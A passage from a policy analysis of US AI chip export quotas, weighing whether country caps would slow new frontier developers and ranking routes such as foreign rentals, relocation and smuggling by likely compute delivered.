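Defenders of quotas worry about a developer that doesn't exist yet, backed by a government with tens of billions of dollars, so their case doesn't depend on Poland or Malaysia being about to overtake OpenAI. A list of today's developers is little help in judging that risk, because an industry can grow quickly from almost nothing. In 1979 almost nobody in Bangladesh could make clothes for Western shops, and six years later the country had 700 export factories.

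Such a newcomer would need hundreds of thousands of chips for its experiments and final run. A cluster that large is hard to hide, since Epoch AI finds such clusters using satellite images and building permits. Smugglers could not supply that many chips quickly. The newcomer could rent chips, but American companies own most of them, and the US government can tell those companies whom to serve. The quota would also get tighter each year without any new decision. On this view, a quota works by keeping a rich newcomer at 50,000 chips while the leaders move from one million to several million.

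This is a good argument, but it depends heavily on control of rentals. Without that control, the newcomer builds or rents in another country. The argument also requires Washington to refuse exemptions to its richest partners, but its policy has been to sell the Emirates and Saudi Arabia more chips than the quota would have allowed.

The Diplomat argues the opposite, that a limit of 50,000 chips would not constrain other countries at all. It describes the limit as 50,000 A100s, but the quota would have allowed about three times as many of that chip. As evidence, it cites the model DeepSeek released a few days after BIS published the rule, which was comparable to the best American ones but was trained on only about 2,000 H800s. Going by DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3, a country using its full quota could repeat V3's final training run in less than two and a half days. Like CSIS, the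 article also expects quotas to push countries towards Chinese suppliers.

Anthropic's figures make this case stronger than it was in 2025, because they concern a leading developer and not only an unusually efficient follower. The weak point is still that DeepSeek's chip-hours leave out its earlier experiments, and that no company has reached the frontier and stayed there with 50,000 H100e in total. Sytsma's model also suggests that higher costs change the decisions of developers who are only just willing to pay, but very few developers seem to be in that position under a country quota.

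A country quota alone is hard to defend on these grounds. Combined with limits on rentals and on the size of training runs, it might delay a determined newcomer by a year or two, but those other limits would cause most of the delay.

### Which routes would carry the most compute

Suppose the United States brought back the Diffusion Rule's quotas and exemptions in 2027 and kept its new restrictions on Chinese rentals. The table ranks the main responses by how much computing power beyond the quotas each would probably bring to users in middle-tier countries over three years. The percentages are judgements about each rank, not results from a model.

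| Rank | Route | Confidence | Likely importance for frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renting from data centres abroad, or from exempt companies at home | 85% | High |
| 2 | Moving companies or planned data centres to less restricted countries | 60% | Moderate |
| 3 | Many separate small orders | 50% | Very low |
| 4 | False customers and transshipment | 50% | Low |
| 5 | Chinese-made chips | 75% | Very low |

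A company limited by a quota would first rent compute abroad, because renting is lawful, quick and already common. King estimates that Chinese companies alone rented at least 670,000 H100e abroad, under much stricter controls than a Polish company would face.

Moving is also lawful but takes longer, because a large data centre takes a year or two to build. The Malaysian site took over three years to go from bare ground to 584,000 H100e. In textiles, real relocation eventually built whole industries, so this route would matter more if the quotas lasted ten years. For chips, most moves would probably be to exempt allies such as Germany or Japan, because another country's quota of 49,900 H100e is too small to attract anyone who wants to train frontier models.

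The order of the next two routes, the small-order exemption and smuggling, is close to a guess. If ten buyers in each of 20 countries used the full exemption, they would legally import 340,000 H100e a year. Smuggling into China was probably larger than that in 2025, but Chinese buyers faced a near-ban and paid very high premiums. A buyer in Warsaw who can legally rent compute in Frankfurt has little reason to pay a smuggler.

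Chinese-made chips come last because China has so few to spare. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China will make in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. The forecast is less certain after 2030.

The order could easily be different for computing power that reaches Chinese developers. Smuggling and renting seem to have been about equally important until 2025. The November 2026 rule makes renting harder, so there is about a 55% chance that smuggling will supply more of their new frontier training capacity in 2027 than foreign rentals. Falsely declaring the customer, as in the Supermicro case, would then be the most important route.

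### Effects on each group

American developers would probably gain very little from quotas. If quotas shifted a third of the rest of the world's 18% share of AI computing power to the United States, the American share would rise from 72% to 78%, an increase of about a twelfth. A third is almost certainly too high, because the 18% includes exempt allies. OpenAI's computing power has been growing fourfold a year, and at that rate it grows by a twelfth in about three weeks.

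The leading companies could also lose sites under a quota. Stargate UAE should reach 2 million H100e by January 2028, more than OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. Its builder, G42, would have had to stop at 320,000 H100e as a national validated end user. There is about a 90% chance that the same five companies would lead in three years with or without country quotas, although their order might change for other reasons.

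If the exemptions survived, large cloud companies would be the clearest winners (75% confidence). They would take market share from local competitors, though a company with foreign plans as large as Oracle's could also lose.

The rich middle-tier states have the most to lose. Without quotas, there is perhaps a 10% chance that a developer based in one of them trains a frontier model by the end of 2028. A country quota alone might lower that to 8%, because the developer could rent compute abroad or get an exemption. Adding strict limits on rentals and training might lower it to 4%. On these rough numbers, the policy's whole effect on who trains frontier models outside the United States and China is a drop of 2 to 6 percentage points. The quota would also lead to cancelled data centres and weaken these states' bargaining power with American companies.

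Quotas would affect Chinese developers mainly through their suppliers. A ceiling on Malaysia or Thailand would make a very large diversion of chips harder to hide, and there is about a 60% chance that quotas would noticeably reduce smuggling through those countries. Quotas would probably not push China out of frontier training. Epoch AI's data show that one Alibaba site, at Zhangbei, had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. If its chips suit training, the site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in less than four months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia will grow from 81,000 H100e to 141,000 by early 2028. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If the claim is right, China can already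 train very large models without foreign chips, though not yet as cheaply or as often as American companies.

A quota would have hardly any effect on training in small countries, because the chance of a frontier developer appearing in Luxembourg or Botswana by 2028 is well under 1% with or without one. Most small countries would never fill their quotas. They might pay slightly more for chips because sellers would face more paperwork, and their companies would keep using models trained in the United States and China.
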